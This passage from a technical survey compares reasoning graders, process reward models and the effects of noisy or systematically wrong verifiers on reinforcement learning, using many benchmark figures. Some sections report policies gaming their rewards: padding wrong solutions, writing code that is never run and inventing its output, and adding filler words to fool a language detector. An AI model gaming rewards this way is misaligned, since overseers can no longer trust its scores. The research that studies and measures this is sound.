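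Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger grader. On RewardBench, their 27-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% with one grade, 88.5% with 32 votes and 89.8% with eight votes and the filter. A 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with one grade. But the comparison favours the small model, because the larger ones were trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 sampled critiques. The largest is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so 32 votes from the small model may well require more computation than one grade from the largest. The votes can run in parallel, though, so eight take little longer than one.

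### Reasoning graders against scalar reward models

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparison with a scalar reward model that has the same base model and similar training data. The DeepSeek researchers built one from Gemma-2-27B. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Scalar reward model | DeepSeek-GRM, one grade | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 or 87.1 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
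| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The first entry has two values because the published figures conflict. The summary gives the scalar model 81.7% on RewardBench, but its scores on the benchmark's four parts average 87.1%. A second scalar model in the study has the opposite mismatch, which suggests that someone swapped the two totals. Depending on which RewardBench figure is correct, the scalar model averages 68.6% or 70.0% over the four tests, compared with 69.9% for a single grade from DeepSeek-GRM. Reasoning once may therefore not have improved the overall score, but 32 samples with the filter scored higher than the scalar model with either figure.

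DeepSeek-GRM's advantage on RMB comes from the harmlessness pairs, where it scored 76.1% and the scalar model scored 51.0%, barely better than chance. On the helpfulness pairs, the scalar model did slightly better, 83.0% to 80.5%. The scalar model also won by seven points on PPE Correctness, which is the most surprising result because one might expect a written check to help most there. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, and that their own grader reasons too weakly to examine an answer thoroughly. When given the correct answer to compare against, the grader scored 91.6%.

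Stronger reasoning reversed the result in other studies, but mainly in larger models. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness, compared with 66.7% for DeepSeek's scalar model, but the judge is more than twice as large and has a different base model. Their smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.2%, below the 61.2% of ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size trained on far more pairs.

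Chen and colleagues found much the same across three benchmarks. Their best 7-billion-parameter grader averaged 73.9%, below the 77.5% of an earlier 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork. Their best graders at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters averaged 79.6% and 81.5%, both above the 78.8% of the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Most of the gain came from RM-Bench, especially its mathematics questions, where the 32-billion-parameter grader scored 91.8% and the best earlier model scored 73%. On RewardBench, INF-ORM still led by about four points.

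Better data can compensate for a lack of reasoning. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model, reasons before scoring, while the 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* does not. The smaller model still came close to RM-R1 on RM-Bench and beat it on RewardBench. It was trained on 26 million preference pairs, compared with roughly 100,000 or fewer for RM-R1, so reasoning may be most useful where preference data are scarce.

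Accuracy on pairs can also hide how much a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the two answers, their 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and their 70-billion-parameter judge on 21.9%. The smaller judge picked the correct answer on 59.2% of pairs in one order but on only 39.1% in both orders. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders raised the 39.1% to 43.9%. A version that scored each answer separately, so order could not matter, reached 53.8% and gave both answers the same score on 9.4% of pairs.

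### How much reasoning is enough

Longer analyses help on some tasks and not others. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes far longer reasoning than DeepSeek-GRM, on 300 RewardBench questions. R1 scored higher on reasoning (95.6%, against 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM with one grade) but lower on safety (73.3%, against 88.0%). R1 had no special training as a grader, which could explain some of the shortfall on safety. But DeepSeek-GRM's own training showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning lengthened its critiques most on reasoning questions, hardly at all on chat, and shortened them slightly on safety. The J1 judges that compared pairs mostly settled at around 500 tokens of analysis, although nothing in their reward penalised length.

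The most systematic study of reasoning length is *Aletheia*, which covers verifiers for computer code. Each verifier reads two to five programs written for the same competition problem and must pick the only one that passes every test, without running any of them. The researchers determined the correct answers beforehand by running all the programs. They trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 such groups of programs and tested them on new problems. The table shows the percentage of groups in which each verifier picked the right program, averaged over four test sets. Guessing would give 32.1%.

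| Starting model and reasoning limit in training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model, 4,096 tokens | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Reasoning model, 4,096 tokens | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning model, 8,192 tokens | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning model, 16,384 tokens | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

At the same token limit, starting from a reasoning model added 2.4 points or less for the two smaller verifiers and 8.4 for the largest. Raising the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens added 1.8 points for the verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, 8.3 for the one with 7 billion and 11.6 for the one with 14 billion. The smallest verifier had nearly stopped improving, but the larger two showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

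Reasoning was particularly useful when the programs were hard to tell apart. One test set contained wrong programs that passed 70 to 90% of the tests, whereas those in training had passed under half. The 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 44.2% on this set as a chat model and 66.8% with the longest reasoning. However, too little reasoning could lower the score. On programs with edits designed to mislead a grader, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 52.2%, while the reasoning model scored 44.0% with the same token limit and 65.0% with 16,384 tokens.

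Voting did not make up for incomplete training. Verifiers trained only on their own correct verdicts did worse with eight votes than fully trained verifiers did with one. Voting did not help the verifiers that started from a chat model, and it helped the others modestly.

On-policy training, in which a verifier learns from verdicts it has just produced, helped less as the verifiers grew. The alternative was DPO on a fixed set of good and bad verdicts. At 1.5 billion parameters, the DPO verifier scored 23.3 points lower than the on-policy one and below chance, because it produced a readable verdict only 43% of the time. At 14 billion, the gap was 6.7 points, and DPO used about a fifth of the compute per training step and was slightly ahead on the hardest comparisons. J1 can be compared in a similar way with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data with DPO. On-policy training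 added 5.7 points to average PPE accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 1.7 at 70 billion.

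## Does grading each step work better than grading the answer?

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A process reward model scores every step, so it can in principle catch a flawed argument that ends in the right answer. It can also identify which part of a failed attempt training should discourage. Training such a model requires a label for each step, which is much harder to obtain than a check of the final answer.

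### Where step labels come from

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known early dataset of step labels. Human annotators marked the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make good use of the annotators' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. A simulation with smaller models suggested that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

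The finished model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scored 0.60. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and a majority vote among the candidates 61.3%. The two reward models had different training sets, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, and the one trained on step labels again did better. They did not use either reward model to train a policy.

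Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated them with a language model. The model finishes the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is "What is the last digit of 7 × 13?" and a solution begins "7 × 13 = 81". The product is 91, so this step is wrong. Of eight completions, seven take the last digit of 81 and answer 1, which is correct, and one answers 8. The soft label is 7/8 and the hard label is 1. The wrong step scores highly because the soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, and this error barely affects that chance. A wrong step can also score highly when the model that writes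 the completions corrects the mistake.

Even rare recoveries distort hard labels. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 completions it is 97%. A correct step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it only 10% of the time leads to success just as often, so no number of completions can distinguish the two cases. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own annotations of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were right, and accuracy fell as they added more completions, apparently because of false positives.

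Soft labels avoid this growing leniency but are imprecise when there are few completions. For example, five successes out of eight give an estimate of 0.625 with a standard error of 0.17. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the true probability of success as a hidden quantity and the completions as samples that depend on it.

Other refinements reduce the number of tests or the labelling errors. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM as finding the first wrong step by binary search, which takes four or five tests for a 16-step solution instead of 16. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and calls the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 15% has a ratio of 0.25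 and fails, although its hard label would probably be 1. The wrong step in the multiplication example would still pass.

A stronger language model can also read the solution and mark each step. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one, which suggests that the smaller model will miss the same kinds of errors as the larger one. A program that checks formal proofs can also provide labels, as in *LeanPRM* (2026).

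### Finding the first wrong step

Alibaba's *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of step graders. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to math problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest error in each, and the researchers kept only solutions on which three annotators agreed, discarding about 30%. The test ignores steps after the first error because their correctness is ambiguous. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still give a wrong answer.

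A grader's score is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one, so a grader that approves almost everything scores poorly. On the hardest problems, one process reward model accepted 86% of the sound solutions but found only 30% of the errors, for a score of 44.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare sources of labels, training each grader from the same 7-billion-parameter model. It also measured how often the final answer was right when each grader picked the best of eight solutions by another model.

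| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Stronger model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection, even though they had the fewest samples and came only from the easier competition problems. The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels.

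The ranking changes for best-of-8, where completion labels on the new data did best. Completion labels estimate the chance of a correct final answer, and best-of-8 scores only the final answer. A grader can even lose accuracy by rejecting a flawed argument that reaches the correct answer. But all the differences are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, better than every grader in the table.

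The researchers then kept only solutions where the completions and the stronger model agreed on the location of the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting grader matched the one trained on all the stronger model's labels. Their released models, built with this filter, scored 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. Changing the training data had raised the 7-billion-parameter score from 28.9 to 73.5, a far larger gain than the 4.8 points from a roughly tenfold increase in size.

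At 72 billion parameters, grading each step worked much better than grading the answer for locating errors, but only slightly better for choosing among eight finished answers. Alibaba's outcome reward model scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, which tests error location, while the process reward model scored 78.3. On best-of-8, the outcome model scored 68.9% and the process model 69.3%.

Size mattered more when Zheng and colleagues prompted ordinary language models to find the error. With eight votes each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models scored 32.6 at 7 billion parameters, 52.2 at 14 billion, 49.3 at 32 billion and 61.2 at 72 billion. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with a single sample. These models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the effects of size and reasoning.

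### Step graders that reason

Reasoning models make good starting points for step graders, but prompting them is unreliable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words in the prompt could move the score by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

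ThinkPRM needed few human labels. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 written checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label, about 8,000 labels in all. They then trained smaller reasoning models to write such checks. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version beat a classifier built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points. The label count understates the supervision, though, because the smaller models also learned from the larger model's written reasoning.

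Human step labels were still useful for choosing which checks to train on. A grader trained on 65,000 checks that matched the step labels did better than one trained on 128,000 checks that matched only the correctness of the final answer.

ThinkPRM also improved with more inference compute. When the researchers made it recheck its verdicts on 200 hard problems, it beat the classifier by 15 points, whereas the untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. In guided search, where a grader repeatedly chooses which partial solutions the policy should continue, averaging four checks from the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by more than 5 points. However, after marking a step wrong, ThinkPRM becomes more likely to mark the following steps wrong too.

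For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a program to test the claim, then runs the program and reads the output before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,000 examples. With several votes per step, its 1.5-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o's score of 61.9 on ProcessBench, and its 7-billion version beat Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter process reward model. Alibaba's model writes no text and makes one pass over the solution, so GenPRM is smaller but uses more computation per grade.

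Both graders learned by imitating written checks. *StepWiser* (2025) instead trains a step judge with reinforcement learning. The policy learns to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks, and each chunk is labeled using completions from before and after it. The judge reasons about the chunk, gives a verdict and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. Most of these methods need known answers at some stage. *ScalePRM* (2025) tries to avoid this by spending more compute on verification.

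### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, step scores can distinguish between answers that would get the same score from a final check. For example, if every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, an attempt that went wrong late could still score higher than one that went wrong immediately.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using PPO and got higher accuracy with a reward after every step than with a single reward from an outcome reward model. On the MATH test, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the single reward. On grade-school problems, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with the single reward. For Llama 2 7B, step rewards led by 0.8 points on MATH and 2.4 points on grade-school problems. But the outcome reward model was a learned model that estimated correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that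 step rewards beat an exact check of the final answer.

The process reward model also lost its advantage over majority voting after the policy was trained. Before training, using the reward model to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the reward model gave 41.1% and the majority vote gave 42.3%. The researchers concluded that their original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

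DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons. General reasoning does not divide obviously into small steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also held that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the grader complicates the whole process. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates reward hacking with a helpfulness reward model, whose flaws the policy exploited while its complex reasoning got worse. This example supports the general concern about reward hacking but does not test step rewards.

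Some independent evidence suggests that intermediate steps are hard to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a policy to answer questions by searching for documents, with QwQ-32B labelling the steps. A frontier model's labels agreed closely with QwQ's on answer steps (kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa was 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, although reasoning steps made up just 10% of the sample.

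How the algorithm combines step scores affects how easily a policy can exploit them. The usual method adds them up. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this accumulates the grader's errors and lets the policy raise its reward through steps the grader scored too high. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes PURE, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table compares summing, taking the lowest score and averaging on invented scores.

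| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps scored 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One wrong step scored 0.1, nine filler steps scored 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| One wrong step scored 0.9 by mistake, nine filler steps scored 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can raise it by padding a wrong solution with harmless steps, which doesn't work if the reward is the minimum. PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the minimum score as its return, and gives later steps no return. The last row shows that using the minimum cannot help if the grader overrates the wrong step itself.

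The minimum may also suit some graders better than others. In best-of-8 selection, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the minimum or product of the step scores worked best for graders trained on labels from people or a stronger model. For graders trained on completions, the last step's score worked better, because that score estimates the chance that the whole solution is right. They did not test whether this also holds in training.

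Developers can also combine step scores with an exact check. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method whose reward is

λ × average step score + (1 − λ) × correctness of the final answer

If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of at most λ and a right one at least 1 − λ. Right answers therefore always outrank wrong ones when λ is below one half, and the step scores only affect the ranking among right answers and among wrong ones. A policy can still exploit the grader on questions where all its answers are wrong.

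Another approach derives step rewards from final answers alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model to predict whether whole solutions are correct. The model's score is the implied reward from DPO, which is based on the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and each term can serve as that token's reward. Adding step-labelled data brought no further improvement.

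PRIME uses these token rewards in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that they enter the advantage calculation directly and that the outcome labels come from checking the policy's answers during training. This means nobody has to define or label steps. But the method doesn't produce a good error detector, at least on a fixed test. Two 7-billion-parameter graders built this way, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench. PRIME also keeps the exact outcome reward in its advantages, so training doesn't rely on the token rewards alone.

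The evidence for step rewards comes from different conditions than the evidence against them. Wang, Li and colleagues saw gains over a learned outcome model with 7-billion-parameter policies and short solutions that divide naturally into steps. DeepSeek was training a far larger model to produce long, free-form reasoning on problems whose answers a program could check, so an imperfect step grader had less to add and more opportunity to do harm.

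Step grading can help most where a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest problems. A final-answer check would reward all of these flawed solutions. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter process reward model found the error in 58% of such cases, while its 7-billion-parameter model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found it in 4%.

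## How many grading errors can training tolerate?

A wrong reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction on one answer, but training averages over many answers. Whether grading errors cancel out depends on how frequent they are and whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts a correct answer with probability t (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false positive rate). If the policy solves a problem with probability p, correct answers contribute tp to the expected reward and wrong ones contribute f(1 − p). Together,

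expected reward = f + (t − f)p

With a perfect grader, t is 1 and f is 0, so the expected reward equals the success rate. With an imperfect one, the same improvement in p raises the expected reward by only t − f times as much. The expected reward also includes f as a constant term, which has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The training signal disappears if the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and it reverses if f exceeds t, because wrong answers then receive more reward on average than correct ones.

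A grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 keeps 80% of the signal. If the policy gives 1,000 answers to a problem it solves half the time, the grader accepts 450 of the 500 correct answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so 90% of the rewarded answers are correct. If the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time, the grader accepts 9 of the 10 correct answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the rewarded answers are correct. Raising that share to 90% would require cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.1%.

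Normalising the rewards adds to the cost on hard problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for large groups the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = f + (t − f)p

At p = 0.5, this gap is 2.0 with a perfect grader and 1.6 with the grader above, a loss of a fifth. At p = 0.01, the gap is 10 with a perfect grader and 2.6 with the imperfect one, a loss of about three quarters. The loss is larger on the harder problem because false positives make acceptances more common, so each one stands out much less.

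In a group of eight answers to that hard problem, all eight have a 92% chance of being wrong. A perfect grader would then reject them all, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The imperfect grader accepts at least one 57% of the time, and training then reinforces a wrong answer. If the errors are random, these updates favour different wrong answers each time and largely cancel out, but they still make training noisier. Harder problems may also be harder to check. Rad and colleagues expect this in programming, where tests tend to cover less of what a difficult program should do.

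### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the averages over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | t − f | Solved after training (%) |
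|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

As predicted, the policy improved when t − f was positive and got worse when it was negative. The drop in the last row is surprisingly large for such a weak reversed signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that answers grew too long as the policy got worse, and the training software gave truncated answers no reward even if they were on the right track.

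The two runs at 0.3 had equally informative graders by this measure, but false positives did more harm. The normalised formula accounts for this. At a success rate of 13%, close to the model's starting point, the gap in advantage is more than twice as large when all the errors are false negatives than when they are all false positives.

According to the theory, random errors slow training without changing where it ends, as long as t exceeds f. A grader with t − f = 0.5 would need roughly twice as much training. The experiment can't confirm this because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy ones were still behind. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to its starting point.

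Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses on easier programming problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python tasks and inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. Without inversions, the model reached an average validation reward of 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. Inverting the results in up to 20% of groups lowered the reward by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, but it dropped sharply at 40%. Because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

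Inverting all the grades in a group is a relatively mild error. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the clean one. Errors on individual answers scramble the ranking within the group. Clean training reached a best reward of 0.900. At 10% noise, the best reward was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups and 0.854 when they flipped each test result separately. Both kinds of noise corrupt the same share of test results, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how much reward is lost.

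### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. The checker rejects the true solution and accepts a particular mistake every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) simulates this by replacing reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the references left most results close to those from clean data. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption in mathematics and science but did worse with 50% corruption on graph problems, as did Llama models.

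Some earlier work claimed much greater tolerance. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on entirely incorrect reference answers gave accuracy within 5% of clean training on a standard mathematics test. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and found that at least 16% of its "incorrect" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had marked an equivalent expression wrong.

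After removing these cases, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data with different shares of wrong references. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong references and by 9.8% when all were wrong. With all references wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. So training on wrong references can seem to work because the model may improve by learning the expected format. References chosen at random were even worse and left the model less accurate than before training.

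Mistakes by human annotators also hurt performance. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 examples taken from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12% lower than the same models trained on corrected ones. This large loss came at a high error rate. When 10 to 30% of references were wrong, both studies found that training still worked, though Zhu and Kang measured a clear drop in performance.

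### A verifier that made the policy worse

Experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta show much less tolerance than these results. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the Principia Collection, about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other mathematical objects. They ran the training once with each of three verifiers, which were the rule-based math-verify, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called general-verifier trained to compare answers, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b. They then did the same with DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The last two columns show the policy's average score over the test benchmarks.

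| Verifier | Agreement with people (%) | Trained on Principia | Trained on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify | 5.95 | 16.30 | 28.67 |
| general-verifier | 82.74 | 9.54 | 29.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.24 | 31.80 | 30.45 |

On the numerical problems, all three verifiers produced similar policies. On the mathematical objects, gpt-oss-120b more than doubled the policy's score, while general-verifier left it lower than before training. The policy trained with general-verifier improved from 18% to 31% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but fell from 12.5% to 0.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

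The agreement figures come from Principia VerifyBench, the set of 168 answers on which math-verify and o3 gave opposite verdicts. Human annotators judged that 75 of these answers matched the reference and 93 did not.

Math-verify could score so badly and still improve the policy because of how the test's answers were selected. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted 5 of the 75 matching answers and 88 of the 93 others, so t − f was about −0.88. If it had graded every answer this way, the policy should have collapsed. The small improvement suggests that it was right on many of the ordinary answers that the test leaves out.

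The result for general-verifier is harder to reconcile with the theory of random errors. It accepted about 93% of the matching answers, and its false positive rate was between 15% and 26%. The range is wide because its published scores are slightly inconsistent. So t − f was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, close to the grader in the first example, and training should have been slower but successful. However, the test used answers from gpt-oss models, and general-verifier may have made more errors on the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers. Aggarwal and colleagues don't describe what the policy learned to write. General-verifier worked well on DeepScaleR, so the damage depended on the kind of answer it had to check.

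The advantage of gpt-oss-120b may also be somewhat overstated. The same model generated the Principia problems and their reference answers, taking a majority vote over eight attempts, so it may recognise the references' notation especially well. Some graders can harm training even when answers are easy to check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained on DeepScaleR and got consistently lower average scores with a language-model judge than with a rule-based checker. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over six tests was 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the rules. Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training with the judge.

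### Why systematic errors do more harm

Random errors affect every kind of wrong answer equally, so correct answers still earn the most on average. Systematic errors favour particular wrong answers. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has a 10% chance of being accepted. If they are systematic, the grader might accept every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which a tenth of them do, and reject the rest. Testing the grader on the starting policy's answers would give the same t and f in both cases.

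A simple policy update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(s × its expected reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here s is the total strength of the updates so far.

| s | Correct answers, random errors | Correct answers, systematic errors | Wrong answers accepted, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 36% | 5.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 97% | 3.6% | nearly 100% |

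With random errors, correct answers become dominant during training. With systematic errors, answers containing the phrase get a reward of 1 while correct ones average only 0.9, so answers with the phrase become dominant and the false positive rate climbs from 10% to nearly 100%. If the grader accepted every correct answer, both kinds would get the same reward, and the success rate would level off at about 9%.

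In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed all of these outcomes in controlled experiments. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. With clean rewards, success rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors only delayed this improvement. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers close to the true value, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled because almost all answers earned the same reward.

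The researchers also made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its success rate levelled off below the rate reached without verifier errors. The success rate fell to nearly zero with "python", because the policy learned to write code that was never run and then invent the output. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded text was at the start of training and whether the behaviour that came with it helped or hurt the arithmetic. Rare patterns that came with poor answers tended to disappear.

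Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, since the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo kept to English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If the verifier rejects every answer to some type of problem, however, the policy can't avoid the errors and learns nothing from those problems.

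Cai and colleagues found that patterned errors can make a model worse even when t − f is well above zero. Their verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format, so t − f was 0.75 or 0.35. A hash of the answer's text determined which answers it misjudged, so identical answers to the same problem always got the same verdict. Training with this verifier lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%.

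Cai and colleagues then corrected for the errors using estimates of t and f, which raised the score to over 31%. One of their methods replaces each reward with (reward − f)/(t − f), which is right on average if the errors are random. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so they bypass the normalisation. The corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected one in two ways, and the gain may not come entirely from the correction. The other method needs only the false negative rate. Zhu and Kang tested it on data with 50% wrong references and found it no better than ordinary GRPO.

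A real judge's errors are probably at least partly systematic. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as rewards. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct outcomes, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run, and what the policy exploited is unknown.

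A low error rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee a good policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but trained a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that existing theory covers random errors but not errors that depend on the answer. It recommends measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers throughout training.

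## Does the most accurate grader train the best policy?

Developers usually pick a grader by its accuracy on a fixed test, which works only if the most accurate graders also train the best policies. For scalar reward models, the link between accuracy and performance is fairly strong in best-of-N sampling and weaker in reinforcement learning. For judges that reason, two controlled experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

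### How well test accuracy predicts the result

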